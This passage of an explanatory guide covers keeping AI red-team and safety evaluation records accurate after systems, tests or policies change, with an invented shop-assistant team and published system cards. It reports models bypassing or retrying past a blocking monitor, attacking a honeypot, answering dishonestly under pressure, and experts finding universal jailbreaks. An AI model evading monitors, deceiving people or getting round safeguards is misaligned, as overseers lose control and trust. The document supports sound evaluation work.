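Removing cases that every version passes lowers each version's pass rate without changing the order. If both of the invented team's versions always pass the same 20 cases, dropping them changes version A's score from 36 of 40 to 16 of 20, and version B's from 37 of 40 to 17 of 20. The gap doubles from 2.5 to 5 percentage points, but the evidence is no stronger, because the same five cases changed result between versions. The team should keep the retired cases in a separate regression list and run them before major releases, in case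 an old failure returns.

A team may also have to retire a case because it is faulty. OpenAI dropped a biology test partly because a name in the test environment included the phrase "single_true", from which some models could work out how many correct answers each question had. The team should write down its rules for retiring cases in advance. Otherwise, people will find faults much more easily in cases that block a release than in cases that pass.

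### Comparing results after the suite changes

The main objection to updating the suite is that the team fixed it so that they could compare scores across versions, and updates prevent that. If version C passes 38 of the old 40 cases and version D passes 35 of a new 40, the team can't tell from those scores whether the system got worse. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier safety reports generally aren't directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

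The team can solve much of this problem with an *overlap run*, in which it runs both suites on the same version before switching. Suppose version C passes 38 of the old cases and 33 of the new ones. Version D's 35 on the new suite is then an improvement of two cases, not a loss of three. OpenAI did something similar when it updated its alignment tests in September 2026 and also ran the new tests on older models. In one test of whether models attack forbidden targets, GPT-5.6 Sol's reported rate was 55.4% before the update and 59.6% afterwards, while Astra's was zero both times. The update therefore had little effect on the comparison between the two models.

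The team shouldn't convert scores from one suite to the other by adding five cases to version D's 35, because the gap between the suites can differ from one version to the next. The converted score would be perfect, and version D might not achieve that on the old suite. If the team still has a working copy of an older version, it can run that version on the new suite instead. Otherwise, it can report the change from A to C on the old suite and the change from C to D on the new one, but each step adds uncertainty.

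Changing only part of the suite at a time also helps. OpenAI's revised test of machine learning skill has 72 problems, combining the most informative ones from its 2024 version with new ones from 2025 and 2026. The invented team might keep 30 cases, replace 10, and report the two groups separately. The 30 allow a direct comparison with earlier versions, and the 10 help show whether progress extends to attacks the developers hadn't seen. The team should make these changes between releases, before anyone has run the next version, so nobody can choose cases to suit its results.

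## When an evaluation record no longer describes the system

Suppose the invented team releases version C, which passed 38 of its 40 cases with the filters on. Six months later, a manager wants to quote "38 of 40" to a customer. The figure is still correct for that run, but whether it describes the product depends on whether the team tested the version it released and on what has changed since.

### Four causes

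The system may have changed since the evaluation, for instance because the team gave the assistant access to customers' email, edited the system prompt, or received a new model from its supplier under the old name. The team may also have changed the test, for instance by replacing the judge with a stricter one. The shop may have changed its safety policy, for instance to let people who share a household account see each other's delivery addresses, so some answers that count as failures in the old cases are now allowed. Or attackers may have found a technique that none of the 40 cases uses.

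| What changed | What the old result still shows | How to update the record |
|---|---|---|
| The system | How the earlier system did | Run the cases on the current system |
| The test or judge | How the system did on the old test | Re-score the stored answers if only the judge changed; otherwise run the cases again |
| The safety policy | Whether the answers met the old rules | Rewrite the pass conditions and re-score the stored answers |
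| The attacks people use | How the system handles the old attacks | Write and run new cases; keep the old results |

A new judge or policy is the easiest change to handle, because the team can re-score the 40 stored answers without running the model. A new attack leaves the 38 passes correct but weakens the broader claim that the assistant resists attack. Two causes can also occur together, as when Anthropic changed both the model and the rule on searching for software vulnerabilities between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

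The system can change while the model stays the same. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots" to GPT-6 Astra's system card. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers and browsers. An agent like this can do harm through actions it can't take in a chat test.

One model can also be part of several systems at the same time. Vetted security specialists can use GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals of cybersecurity requests, so a refusal rate from the standard product doesn't apply to them. Similarly, one score couldn't cover the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had in use at once. OpenAI also warns that comparison figures for an older model in a new system card may come from a later version than the original release.

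A model's good evaluation record doesn't carry over to its successor. Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026, later revised) reports 620 judge-confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 under four families of attack, one of them only partly run. It reports 1,282 from Fable 5.1 under two families. However, a different model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1.

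### Records that never fitted the released version

Some records never described the released product, because the developer tested one version and released another. Engineers often keep improving a model during testing, so by the time they finish testing one *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, a newer one is ready. A late patch can have the same effect, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards and the AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final configuration.

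If the evaluation record already didn't match the system before release, the developer has to run the tests again on the released version or explain why the earlier results should still apply. A re-test after the next change won't correct that record.

OpenAI's system card for o1, its December 2024 reasoning model, led to an early public dispute over test results that didn't all come from the released version. Readers noticed that o1 scored worse than its own preview version on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that some benchmarks hadn't been run on the release version. The "preparedness" tests, which look for dangerous capabilities, used an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Asked why OpenAI didn't repeat the tests and revise the card, Roon replied that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added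 that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, not to show off what they could do.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi objected that the card was released with o1 and was supposed to check it for dangerous capabilities, but included scores from a weaker checkpoint. Such scores give a lower limit on what the released model can do, whereas a safety decision needs an upper limit. Zvi also complained that the card didn't make the mismatch clear. Zvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and got no substantive answer.

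Zvi's objection is right about tests of capability. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it scores 50% or more on some test, and a checkpoint scores 45%. If later training adds eight points, the released model is above the threshold, but its record still shows 45%. Roon's argument would work only if the tested checkpoint were at least as capable as the released model, and Roon said the opposite.

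For refusals, the direction of the error is harder to predict. A model that follows instructions better may obey its safety rules more reliably, but also an attacker's instructions. Zvi's claim that almost none of the card described the released o1 goes further than Roon's remarks, which covered the preparedness tests and some other benchmarks.

xAI was more open about the mismatch. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all the evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". That warns readers, but they can't judge how much it matters because xAI doesn't describe what changed between that checkpoint and the release.

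The card is also unclear about the system prompt. xAI writes that the system prompt tells Grok 4 Fast to be honest, and later that the deployed prompt has no explicit instruction against deception. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, the model answered dishonestly 47% of the time with reasoning on, and 21% with an added honesty instruction, so readers can't be sure which figure describes the product. Such small contradictions are easy to introduce when a company adapts one model's report for the next, and part of the card refers to "Grok 4 Code" instead of Grok 4 Fast.

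xAI carried some conclusions forward as well. It left its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks unchanged from Grok 4, and reported that Grok 4 Fast's dangerous capabilities approached but stayed below Grok 4's. That is a reasonable argument about capability, since a weaker model is unlikely to give more dangerous help than a stronger one that the company has already assessed. It would be a poor argument about refusals, because a weaker model can be easier to jailbreak.

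Even large developers can test the version they release. A late-2025 comparison of eight companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, notes that four ran their final biological and chemical safety tests on the released versions of their models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and GLM-4.6). The other four may have done the same, though the comparison doesn't note it.

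### Using one version's results for another

A developer may also decide in advance to use one version's results for another. OpenAI (2026) generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with a setting that uses *parallel test-time compute* (several pieces of reasoning done side by side before answering). OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

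In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the best system in the world at many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. They became interested after accidentally spending $6,000 to run a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and seeing that Pro did noticeably better. They found no public safety results for either Pro version, but acknowledged that OpenAI might have run private tests.

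A commenter suggested OpenAI's likely reasoning. Pro probably uses the same weights as the ordinary model, produces several lines of reasoning and selects the best. Outsiders could build something similar by querying the ordinary model many times, so a safety assessment of that model should already allow for it. Mahajan and the co-author then corrected their post to acknowledge that Pro was probably not a separate model, and that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. But they kept their main point that the strongest system on sale should have public safety results.

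OpenAI's earlier practice partly supports both sides. OpenAI tested the Pro version of GPT-5 on biology because parallel compute can raise scores and the ordinary version was already near the company's "High" risk threshold. That is a sensible rule for capability tests, since a modest boost matters only when the ordinary version is just below a threshold. In that case, the developer has to test the stronger setting.

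The rule is less useful for jailbreaks, because parallel compute could make a system either safer or less safe. Suppose a setting produces eight independent answers and picks one, and each has a 2% chance of being unsafe. If it picks the most detailed answer, and unsafe answers are always more detailed than safe ones, the failure rate rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or about 15%. If it avoids unsafe answers, it fails only when all eight are unsafe, which almost never happens. Evaluators can't tell from the 2% figure alone which case is closer to the truth.

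A team can check whether a proxy gives the same results as the release version by running a few cases on both, but a small check is weak evidence. If ten randomly chosen cases get the same verdict on both versions, the 95% upper bound on the share of cases that differ is still 26%. With a suite of only 40 cases, the team should run them all on the version it releases.

### When only the test changes

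OpenAI's alignment tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how far a score can move when the developer revises the test. One test uses Auto-review, a second model that blocks commands it classifies as unsafe in OpenAI's coding tool. Each attempt starts just after Auto-review has blocked an action. The tested model fails if it retries a similar command or tries to bypass Auto-review, and passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the task. Another test places a *honeypot*, a decoy that a well-behaved model should leave alone, in the software around a very hard hacking exercise.

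OpenAI published the first results on 3 September 2026 and results from slightly updated tests on 22 September:

| Result at maximum reasoning effort | First version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Sol tried to get round Auto-review | 5% | 7.3% |
| Sol exploited a gap in Auto-review's setup | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Sol attacked the honeypot | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra did any of these | 0% | 0% |

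Sol's total failure rate rose by almost half between the two versions of the test. A release gate that allowed a 6% failure rate would have passed Sol on the first version and blocked it on the second. The increase was all in milder failures, mostly retrying similar commands, and the rate of more serious failures stayed the same. A team can see this only if it records failures by type.

Either increase could be due to chance if the tests were small. If the attempts were independent, the rise from 5% to 7.3% would be statistically significant only with about 840 or more attempts on each version of the test, and the honeypot increase only with about 1,060 or more.

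The definition of a failure may also have changed. OpenAI described the 55.4% as "substantial" attacks on the honeypot and the 59.6% as attempts to exploit it, most of which succeeded. If the second description includes weaker attempts, part of the increase comes from counting more kinds of behaviour. A record should therefore include the exact rule for counting a failure as well as the test's name.

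### Keeping a dated change log

Readers can compare the two sets of alignment results because OpenAI kept both. It left the original figures in the main part of Astra's system card, added a note about the updated tests, and put the new figures in an appendix. A dated change log at the top of the card lists six changes in the first four weeks:

| Date | Changes |
|---|---|
| 9 September | A clearer account of how the alignment tests relate to training, with more on their limitations; a revised section on models that reason about how developers will grade or monitor them, without an earlier comparison chart |
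| 22 September | Corrected health scores; an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna; a note about the updated alignment tests |
| 29 September | An appendix on dots |

Some of these entries change what a result means without changing the number. For example, the 9 September update includes a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings. Someone who had already copied Astra's 0% into a risk assessment would need that warning as much as they would need a corrected number.

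OpenAI handled the health correction less helpfully. It had misconfigured its runs of HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, and replaced Astra's scores with corrected ones. The card now gives 64.7 for the version of the test aimed at clinicians, but it doesn't include the earlier score or describe the mistake. Only readers who kept the old score can calculate the size of the error, and none can tell whether the same mistake might affect other tests.

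The invented team can avoid this by putting the old result, the new result and the reason for the change in each entry. An entry might read: "4 May: We replaced the judge and re-scored version C's stored answers. The pass count fell from 38 of 40 to 37 of 40 because case 31 now fails. The system did not change." The team should also keep the original record so that anyone who relied on it can still look it up.

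### Expiry dates and change triggers

A team can decide in advance when to stop relying on a result. An *expiry date* ends its use after a fixed time, such as three months. A *change trigger* ends its use when the system changes in a specified way, such as getting a new tool or a new model.

Expiry dates are easy to check and don't depend on anyone noticing a change. But if the team releases a new version every two weeks, a three-month limit would let one result cover about six versions. People may also treat a result as valid just because it hasn't expired. And when a result does expire, the team has to repeat the evaluation even if nothing has changed.

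Retesting in response to changes follows the risk more closely. The AI Security Institute suggested in its early lessons that outside evaluators could retest a released system after significant changes, such as new tools, additional training for a particular field, or the ability to read longer texts. It also listed outside developments that could prompt retesting, including new software for building agents and new ways of getting around safeguards.

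Triggers fail when nobody notices the change or when each change seems too small to count. Suppose the team makes ten small edits to the system prompt, and each turns 2% of the remaining passes into failures. A single edit affects fewer than one of version C's 38 passes on average, so nobody thinks it worth a full run. After all ten, about 82% of the passes remain (0.98<sup>10</sup>), so about seven of the 38 have become failures. The team should therefore compare the current system with the version it last tested in full, not with the previous release.

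The two remedies work best together, so that a result lapses when the system changes or when its expiry date passes, whichever comes first. Each calls for different tests. After a change to the system, the old cases are useful because they may reveal a regression. If a result expires and the system hasn't changed, running the same 40 cases again will mostly give the same verdicts, apart from chance. Attackers may have changed in the meantime, so the team should spend most of its effort on new cases.

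### What the law requires after a change

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses both remedies. Companies can choose to follow it to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety section applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed that this section would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company writes a "Model Report" that justifies why the risks from its model are acceptable. The report also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The examples cover all the main ways for a record to go out of date except a change of safety policy:

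- The model has changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers.
- People use the model differently, or developers have built it into different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have cast doubt on the earlier tests, or testing methods have greatly improved.

If a company deliberately changes a model already on the market and the change requires an updated report, that report and the full risk assessment behind it "need to be completed before the change is made available on the market". If something else makes the update necessary, the company has a reasonable time after it becomes aware of the problem.

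The calendar rule applies to each company's most capable models, which need an updated report at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model meets the code's criteria for being as safe as a reference model. Every update needs a change log with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

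Under the code, a "full" assessment can include earlier results, because companies needn't repeat parts that are "still appropriate". Companies and regulators may disagree about which results still apply, and about what "materially" means. But the examples include extra computing power at the time of answering, so a company that follows the code can't assume that a setting like Pro makes no difference.

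The *Safety and Security Chapter* also requires companies to review their overall safety procedures every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

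California's SB 53 has a similar but less detailed trigger. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must also publish a safety framework that describes how they update it and any criteria that trigger an update, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. They must update the framework at least once a year, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains.

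New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same trigger for transparency reports. A developer's framework has to address when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The developer therefore has a large part in deciding which changes count, but it has to publish its approach in advance, which makes it harder to call an inconvenient change minor later.

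The state rules mainly require developers to publish, while the European code also requires them to finish a risk assessment before a changed model goes on sale. None of these rules would apply to the invented team's shop assistant, but the team can still borrow the most useful requirement. On the day it records a result, it can write down the changes that would make the result invalid. For version C, these might include any change to the model or system prompt, any new tool, a looser filter, a leak of customer data, and a published attack that works on similar assistants.

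### A checklist for an old result

Someone who wants to rely on an old result can work through these questions:

1. **Which version did the team test?** If it wasn't the exact version that users received, describe the result as a proxy and list the known differences.
2. **What has changed in the system since?** Compare the model identifier, system prompt, tools, filters and settings with those in the record. Ask the supplier about changes to the model, and add up the small changes.
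3. **Does the result cover these users?** Another product, access level or reasoning setting may be a different system.
4. **Are the cases, judge and counting rule the same?** If not, re-score the stored answers or run the old and new tests on one version before comparing scores.
5. **Do the pass conditions match the current safety policy?** If not, rewrite them and re-score the stored answers.
6. **Has anyone corrected the result?** Check the change log, and look for the old figure in documents that quoted it.
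7. **Have new attacks or incidents appeared?** Try the new attacks on the current system. Until then, cite the old result only for the attacks it covered.
8. **How close was the result to the threshold?** A small change matters more to a version that passed by one case.
9. **Has the result expired?** If the system hasn't changed, put most of the effort into new cases.
10. **Can the written record answer these questions?** If it can't show what the team tested, run the full suite on the current version.

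## Reporting a partial re-test beside the last full result

The team in the invented example shouldn't put "39 of 40" on the release form, because no version of its system ever got that score. The figure adds version A's 36 passes to version B's three passes in a re-test of four cases.

### What version B might score

Suppose the team now ran the missing 36 cases on version B and kept the four results it already has. Version B would score 3 if all 36 failed and 39 if they all passed. In general, if s cases have passed on the new version and the team hasn't yet run u cases, the full score will be from s to s + u. The figure on the draft form is the top of that range.

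The range doesn't depend on any assumptions about the patch, but it is too wide to guide a decision. To narrow it, the team has to assume something about the 36 cases:

| Assumption about the 36 cases | Full score for version B |
|---|---|
| All of them pass | 39 |
| The patch did no harm, but about 2.8 fail by chance, as in the earlier example of re-running an unpatched system | About 36 |
| A fifth of them fail, as in a typical comparison in Sheng and Lu's study of model updates | About 32 |
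| All of them fail | 3 |

A failure rate of one fifth is probably too pessimistic for a small patch, since Sheng and Lu compared whole new models on tests of ability. But even a harmless patch would probably leave version B below 39.

The team's release rule requires at least 38 passes, so version B can meet it only if no more than one of the 36 cases fails. If each case had an independent 1% chance of failing, version B would meet the rule 95% of the time. At 5% per case, it would do so 46% of the time, and at 10%, 11% of the time. The team doesn't know which of these rates is closest to the truth and can't determine that from the four results it has.

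The rule also forbids severe failures. Suppose ten of the 40 cases are severe, and the four that the team re-ran include only one of them, case 37. Version B then has no results for the other nine, which probably matters more to the decision than the range of possible scores.

### Building the record

The team should begin with the last full result and leave it unchanged. If somebody later finds a mistake in it, they can add a note. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and attributed the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It left 0.868 in the table and explained the problem in a footnote. Readers can see both the result and the objection to it, but without a corrected score they can't check whether the translations account for the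 whole drop.

The report should give the partial result next, with its own denominator, as three of four cases passed and 36 not run. It should leave out the percentage, because readers would be tempted to compare 75% with version A's 90%. The team should also record why it chose those four cases. Re-testing the four failures provides no evidence about the other 36 cases, whereas testing a random sample of the 36 would have provided some evidence about the rest. If the team tried any other cases on version B, it should record those results too.

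Any argument for carrying old results forward needs a separate entry, so that nobody mistakes it for a test result. If the patch edited the system prompt, the team has no good argument and should write "none". If the patch instead added a filter that can only block answers, and 24 of the 36 passes came from one-turn cases that require a refusal, the team could argue that those 24 still hold. Apart from chance variation, version B's possible score would then be 27 to 39 instead of 3 to 39. The record should give both ranges and name the person who made the argument.

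The top of the finished record might look like this:

| Entry | Version B |
|---|---|
| Last full result | Version A, 10 March 2026: 36 of 40 passed, one attempt per case, filters on |
| Change since then | Edited system prompt |
| Partial re-test | Version B, 17 March 2026: 3 of 4 passed, one attempt per case, filters on; 36 not run |
| Reason for choosing these cases | Version A failed them |
| Argument for carrying results forward | None, because the system prompt can affect every case |
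| Possible full score | 3 to 39 |
| Severe cases not run | 9 of 10 |

Below it, the team keeps one row per case. These are six of the 40 rows:

| Case | Severity | Version last tested | Date | Safe attempts | Judge | Result for version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | High | A | 10 March | 1 of 1 | Judge 1 | Not run |
| 36 | Low | A | 10 March | 1 of 1 | Judge 1 | Not run |
| 37 | High | B | 17 March | 1 of 1 | Judge 1 | Passed |
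| 38 | Low | B | 17 March | 1 of 1 | Judge 1 | Passed |
| 39 | Low | B | 17 March | 1 of 1 | Judge 1 | Passed |
| 40 | Low | B | 17 March | 0 of 1 | Judge 1 | Failed |

Without the last column, a reader could repeat the original mistake by counting the rows in which every attempt was safe and getting 39 again. The case table also doesn't show version A's failures on cases 37 to 40, which is another reason to keep the full run intact.

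"Judge 1" should refer to a fixed combination of judge and instructions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends recording the versions of the judge model, the scoring rubric and the guidelines for human labellers.

For a decision-maker, the team can reduce all this to two sentences:

> We ran only four of our 40 red-team cases on version B, the four that version A had failed, and it passed three. Version A passed the other 36 cases, but we haven't run them on version B, and they include nine of our ten high-severity cases.

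The summary puts the missing result first because some people will stop reading after a few words. It also avoids the word "fixed" because three passes in four would not be unusual even if the patch had done nothing.

### Old and new figures in one published table

Large developers also seem to mix old results with new ones. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 compares seven models on eight categories of difficult conversations. Its figures for the three oldest models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all in their "Thinking" versions) are identical to those in the April card for GPT-5.5. All 24 match to three decimal places. The figures for GPT-5.5 itself changed in seven of the eight categories. Here are four of the categories, with higher scores meaning safer answers:

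| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking, April card | GPT-5.4 Thinking, July card | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Violence, renamed "gore" in July | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 |

OpenAI warns that scores on these tests vary somewhat from run to run, so 24 exact matches would be very unlikely if it had retested the older models. It probably copied their scores from the earlier card, though the table doesn't mark any figure as copied.

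Copying old scores saves work and does no harm if the test hasn't changed. But for the July card, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests. In April, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.943 on hate and 0.790 on harassment, so a simple combination of the two would be lower than 0.943. The July table still lists 0.943, which suggests that the older models' scores come from the old hate test and the newer models' scores from the merged one.

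This could mislead someone checking for regressions. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.945, which is better than GPT-5.5's new score of 0.917 but worse than GPT-5.4's 0.987. If the test or the judge became stricter between April and July, part of the apparent decline since GPT-5.4 is due to that change. OpenAI could have prevented the confusion by marking each copied score with its original date.

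### The GPT-5.5 safeguard tests

The April card also contains a real partial re-test. Besides the AI Security Institute's six-hour jailbreak, it covers separate campaigns that OpenAI ran with outside red-teamers. OpenAI makes four relevant statements, each of which supports a different conclusion:

| What OpenAI reports | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work | Experts could defeat the safeguards that the institute tested | How long it would take to defeat the final safeguards |
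| OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times | OpenAI responded to the finding | Whether the updates stopped the jailbreak |
| A configuration issue kept the institute from verifying the final safeguards | The institute has no result for them | Whether its jailbreak still worked at launch |
| At launch, the safeguards blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from the other campaigns | The final safeguards stopped a set of known attacks | The number of attacks, and how well the safeguards resist others |

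The successful re-test covers the jailbreaks from the other campaigns. OpenAI may have tried the institute's jailbreak on the final safeguards itself, but the card doesn't mention such a test. A hurried reader could conclude that the institute found a jailbreak, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and the new safeguards blocked it. That would repeat the invented team's mistake of using a result from one test in place of a missing result from another.

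Even for the other campaigns, the claim covers only jailbreaks that were both "verified" and "high-severity", and the card doesn't give the number of milder jailbreaks or of reports that OpenAI couldn't confirm. Still, the test used the final launch configuration, so it is more relevant to the released product than a larger test of an earlier configuration would be. OpenAI also reports that these campaigns helped confirm that later configurations resisted previously seen attacks better than earlier ones.

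OpenAI makes a similar claim about biology. It reports that persistent experts could get the model itself to give prohibited help, but a classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. The final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from their attempts. Reporting the model's weakness separately from the whole system's performance lets readers see how much the result depends on the classifier.

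News reports changed or omitted an important detail of the institute's test. OpenAI writes that the configuration issue was in "the version provided", apparently meaning the copy it gave the institute. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the issue in "the deployed version". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the issue prevented verification but doesn't say which version was affected. If only the test copy was faulty, users had properly configured safeguards that the institute hadn't checked. If the deployed version was faulty, users may have had weaker protection than OpenAI intended. OpenAI was closer to the events and its account is probably right, but it has an interest in how people interpret them. Anyone summarising a failed re-test should copy the exact description of what went wrong.

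Three months later, OpenAI described the limits of its re-tests more carefully. In each of several rounds of testing on GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks, often within hours. OpenAI reports that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" from the institute, and that the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. However, the phrase "worked to" leaves it unclear whether every jailbreak failed when OpenAI tried it again.

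OpenAI's own automated search gives a clearer before-and-after result. The strongest universal jailbreak it found let GPT-5.6 Sol complete 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, despite the safeguards. After further changes, the figure fell to 0% "for this attack". With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks under the same jailbreak, close to its normal 83.6%. So the 0% came from the safeguards, not from the jailbreak damaging the model's ability. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks behind the 0%. With 100 independent tasks, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be about 3%, and with 1,000 it would be about 0.3%.

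### Misleading wordings and their corrections

Most misleading summaries of a partial re-test give correct numbers but leave out the version or the denominator, or use a verb that overstates the result. The last two examples in the table concern other invented tests.

| Misleading wording | Problem | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Version B passes 39 of 40." | 36 of the passes belong to version A | "Version B passed 3 of the 4 cases we ran. We didn't run the other 36." |
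| "Red-team result: 36 of 40," on version B's form | The result is for version A | "Version A, the last version we tested in full, passed 36 of 40." |
| "The pass rate fell from 90% to 75%." | It compares the whole suite with four cases chosen because they had failed | "Three of version A's four failures passed on version B." |
| "We found no regressions." | All four re-run cases had already failed, so none could regress | "We haven't tested for regressions." |
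| "The patch fixed three failures." | A single pass may be luck | "Three of the four failed cases passed once after the patch." |
| "Version B has a 75% probability of resisting these attacks." | Four attempts are too few for a useful estimate | "We observed three safe results in four attempts." |
| "We mitigated all 12 findings." | It may mean that the team changed something or that a re-test succeeded | "We changed the safeguards after all 12 findings. We re-tested ten, and the system blocked nine." |
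| "An outside laboratory tested our safeguards." | The laboratory may have tested an earlier configuration | "The laboratory tested the March safeguards. It hasn't tested the current ones." |

The correction for "probability" follows *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, which recommends "observed rate" or "failure frequency" for test results. It reserves "probability" for calibrated estimates, meaning those checked against how often the predicted events occur.

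Published reports often say that findings were "mitigated." OpenAI states that it mitigated all the findings from four private red-teaming companies before launching GPT-5.6. It doesn't say how many findings there were or how many re-tests were successful, although including both numbers would have made the sentence only slightly longer.

### When software merges the results

A dashboard that shows the latest result for each case will produce "39 of 40" automatically, because the four new results replace four old ones. If the team then makes another patch and re-runs only case 40, the one remaining failure, a pass will change the display to 40 of 40. But the newest version has been tested on only one case, so its full score could be anywhere from 1 to 40.

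If a server crashes during a full run of version B, the team can rerun the interrupted cases under its rule for invalid runs and merge the results, because the system and conditions are the same. Results from before and after a patch should stay separate, even if the patch changed only one sentence of the system prompt.

A short trial will show whether a tool carries old results forward to a new version. The team can run two easy cases, change the version label, rerun one of them, and check how many results the tool reports for the new version. If it reports two, it has carried one forward. In that case, the team should either filter by version before copying any score or export each run to its own file.

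Version labels can also cause trouble when people combine results from several sources. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects published test results for AI models. One model may appear in different sources as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so the system maps such variants to a common identifier. Otherwise, results for the same model would end up in unconnected records. But a team testing patches needs to keep versions separate, so it should give each one its own identifier and group them by product only for display.

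Evaluation Cards also breaks each score down by test group, test, subset of questions and scoring rule, so a reader can trace a headline figure to the measurement behind it. For a red-team suite, the team could add the system version and run date to this breakdown. A reader who traced a total of 39 would then see that it combined results from two versions and two dates, and the mistake would be obvious.

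### What current reporting standards require

Reporting standards for AI evaluations mostly concern tests of ability, but several of their requirements suit a partial re-test. One of the 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to state which versions they tested and whether any was identical to the version they released. If they tested only other versions, they can get full credit for that criterion by estimating how the released model's capabilities differ, and a brief description in words is enough.

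For the invented team, that description might be "version B has an edited system prompt". This helps readers decide how far to trust version A's result, but doesn't show that version B would still pass the 36 cases version A passed. STREAM assesses how clearly a developer reports an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a team could describe a four-case re-test perfectly and still have very little evidence about version B.

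STREAM also requires developers to give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, and to describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The last requirement would be useful in a release meeting, where the person making the decision should know if one engineer thinks the edited prompt is harmless and another wants to run all 36 cases first. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a follow-up, shows how outsiders can use such a standard by checking three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's criteria.

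STREAM points to medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials made published results easier to judge. Under CONSORT, researchers account for every participant, including those who dropped out. A case that the team didn't re-run is a similar gap. Leaving it out, or filling it with an earlier measurement, would make the evidence look more complete than it is.

Newer guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever they compare results. It also advises them to document each refinement they make to a test between runs, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The invented team can do the same for patches by recording the edit to the prompt,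 the failures that led to it and the re-test result. The guidance doesn't cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results, so it doesn't settle whether an old pass can count for a new version.

NAAIMES builds on draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft's practices cover choosing a test, running it and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

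Published results fall far short of these standards. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure were reported without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Differences in unreported settings may explain some of these gaps, but readers can't check. They would have the same problem with the team's two runs if the team hadn't recorded that the filters were on for both.

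### Whether the report is too long for a release meeting

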